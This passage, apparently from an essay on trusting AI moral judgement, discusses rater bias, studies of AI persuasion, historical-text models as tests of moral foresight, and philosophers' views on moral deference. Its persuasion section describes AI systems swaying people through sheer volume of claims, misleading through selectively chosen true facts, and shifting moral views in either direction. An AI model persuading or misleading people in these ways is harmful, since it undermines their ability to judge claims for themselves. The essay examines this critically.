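All this is good evidence that people find the advice helpful, but not that it is right, because raters judge it by the values they already have. A newspaper columnist in Charleston in 1840 could have earned excellent ratings for thoughtful advice on how to treat one's slaves, while an abolitionist would have done badly. Similarly, if a machine correctly concluded that *w* should be negative where its raters had not, its advice would probably get lower ratings than advice that compromised between the doctors' views.

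### Being persuaded

A machine with an unpopular view could try to win people over by argument, but its success might not show that the view was right. Recent experiments suggest that AI systems are persuasive for reasons other than being right.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most, an AI system or a human tried to increase someone's support for a policy chosen in advance. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the policies and had paid time to research them. AI systems still raised support by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for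 professional fundraisers.

Much of the advantage seems to come from the number of claims a system makes. An AI system made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. So people may have responded to the amount of evidence a system offered without being able to tell how much of it was sound.

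Newer systems may be able to persuade people without false claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot persuaded people while 95.7% of its claims scored above the threshold for accuracy. But a system can mislead with true claims by leaving others out. It could tell the hospital 37 true facts about the harm of long waits, and none about the years of life lost by giving kidneys to patients who gain less from them.

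These experiments concerned policies and giving, but chatbots can also change moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral an act was on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot had instructions to raise low ratings and lower high ones. A system that can move people's views in either direction will sometimes persuade them of something false.

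Being persuaded is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the arguer succeeds more often when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a colleague persuades a doctor 30% of the time when he argues for the right answer and 10% of the time when he argues for the wrong one. If she starts at even odds and he persuades her, she should be 75% confident that he is right. Now suppose a machine persuades her 90% of the time when it argues for the right answer and 80% of the time when it argues for the wrong one. If she again starts at even odds and it persuades her, she should be only 53% confident that it is right, even though it is far more persuasive than her colleague.

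Waiting might help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so a view that fades was not necessarily wrong. The hospital could instead have two equally capable machines argue opposite sides. The doctors would then hear the best case for each answer, though they might still weigh the cases differently.

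### Would a machine from 1700 have opposed slavery?

History might come closer to providing correct answers to check a model against. Evans proposes training models only on text from before some date and comparing their forecasts with what happened next, or testing whether a model that knows nothing after 1989 can invent the web. Researchers could test ethical judgement in the same way by training a model on text from before 1700, letting it reason for a long time, and seeing whether it condemned slavery more firmly than its sources did. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

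Existing historical models mostly reproduce the views of their time. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text written before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people each talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict how it would judge morally contested situations. Compared with the GPT-5.5 group, the talkie group became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. GPT-5.5 is also far more capable, so the dates of the training text may not explain all of the difference. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model of Classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

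Greater size does not obviously improve a model's judgement. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two models trained on Polish text written before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller one, with 107 million parameters, produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one, with 349 million, wrote in the style of a demographic study but made up inconsistent numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one place and 82,000 in the whole province three lines away. These are single samples from two very small models, but they illustrate how a more capable system could make a prejudice look more respectable without correcting it.

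*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing moral foresight. The researchers adapted versions of Meta's Llama 3 to texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st and measured each version's values with 5,104 questions. One of their challenges gives a system the preferences of earlier centuries and scores how close it gets to the values of later ones. They compared systems that only kept up with each century's values with systems that also projected the trend forwards. With one common training method, the best projecting system scored 29.5 and the best non-projecting one 23.3. With another method, the non-projecting system scored slightly higher, 31.7 to 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

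A more basic problem is that Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text, so its 13th-century version may already reflect later moral views. The projections also extend trends in people's preferences and involve no moral reasoning. A trend could have predicted some later opinions without giving anyone a reason to hold them.

Forecasting opinion and judging well are different skills. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) set out to test whether language models can predict the results of later surveys. One question was what share of Americans would say in 2024 that same-sex relations are not wrong, a share that had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. If a model correctly predicted a fall, that would not be evidence that such relations had become worse.

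A useful historical test would therefore compare the same model with more and less reasoning, and count its failures as well as its successes. Suppose that after brief reasoning a model departs from the common opinion of its time on 20 of 200 questions, and later generations agree with it on 8 of those. After long reasoning, it departs on 60. If later generations agree with it on 24 of those, the success rate is still 40%, and the extra reasoning has only made the model more unconventional. If they agree with it on 45, the rate rises to 75%, and the extra reasoning has probably helped the model anticipate later opinion.

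Even this test has weaknesses. A modern editor's preface in the training data could reveal to the model that slavery ended. Evans adds that what people preserve from the past depends on what they care about now. Libraries may have kept abolitionist pamphlets more carefully than their opponents' replies, which would make the judgements of a model trained on them look further ahead of their time than they are. Later opinion isn't always right, as the 1927 ruling on forced sterilisation shows. The test would be most convincing for changes that almost everyone now accepts, but those are no longer contested.

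### Taking a machine's word for it

Suppose the hospital somehow established that a machine judged better than its doctors. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctors should then practise moral deference, which means accepting the machine's verdicts without seeing why they are right.

Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people have strong reasons not to defer in this way. She describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat. A reliable friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her without thinking it through. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it in her own words or work out what it implies for similar cases, such as wearing leather. For Hills, acting well includes acting for the reasons that make an act right, which requires understanding.

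Sarah McGrath pointed out in the same year that realists need to explain why deferring to someone else about ethics seems less natural than deferring to a weather forecaster. If there are moral facts that some people know better than others, deferring to those people should seem just as natural. One possible explanation is that people have no independent way to check who is reliable about ethics. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but they have to use their own moral judgements to assess a moral expert's record.

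David Enoch, who defended deference in 2014, imagines having to decide whether to support a war when a friend's judgement about wars is more reliable than his own. If he relies on his own judgement anyway, he increases the risk of supporting an unjust war, and other people will suffer for it. The argument seems strong in the kidney case. A patient who dies because a doctor wanted to think for herself would have good grounds for complaint. Paulina Sliwa, who also defends deference, notes that people often ask friends for moral advice, for instance when they suspect that their own interests are distorting their judgement, and nobody thinks this odd.

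The doctor could follow the machine today and keep trying to understand its reasons, which would meet part of Hills's concern. But Enoch's argument needs evidence that the adviser is more reliable. For a friend, the evidence might be that we often disagreed with her at first and later decided she was right. A persuasive machine could produce a similar record by changing the doctor's mind, even if its verdicts were wrong. To guard against that, the hospital could ask doctors who had never heard the machine's arguments to review its old verdicts years later. If they agreed with it more often than its original critics had, this would be some evidence in its favour, provided the machine had not also changed the opinions of everyone around them.
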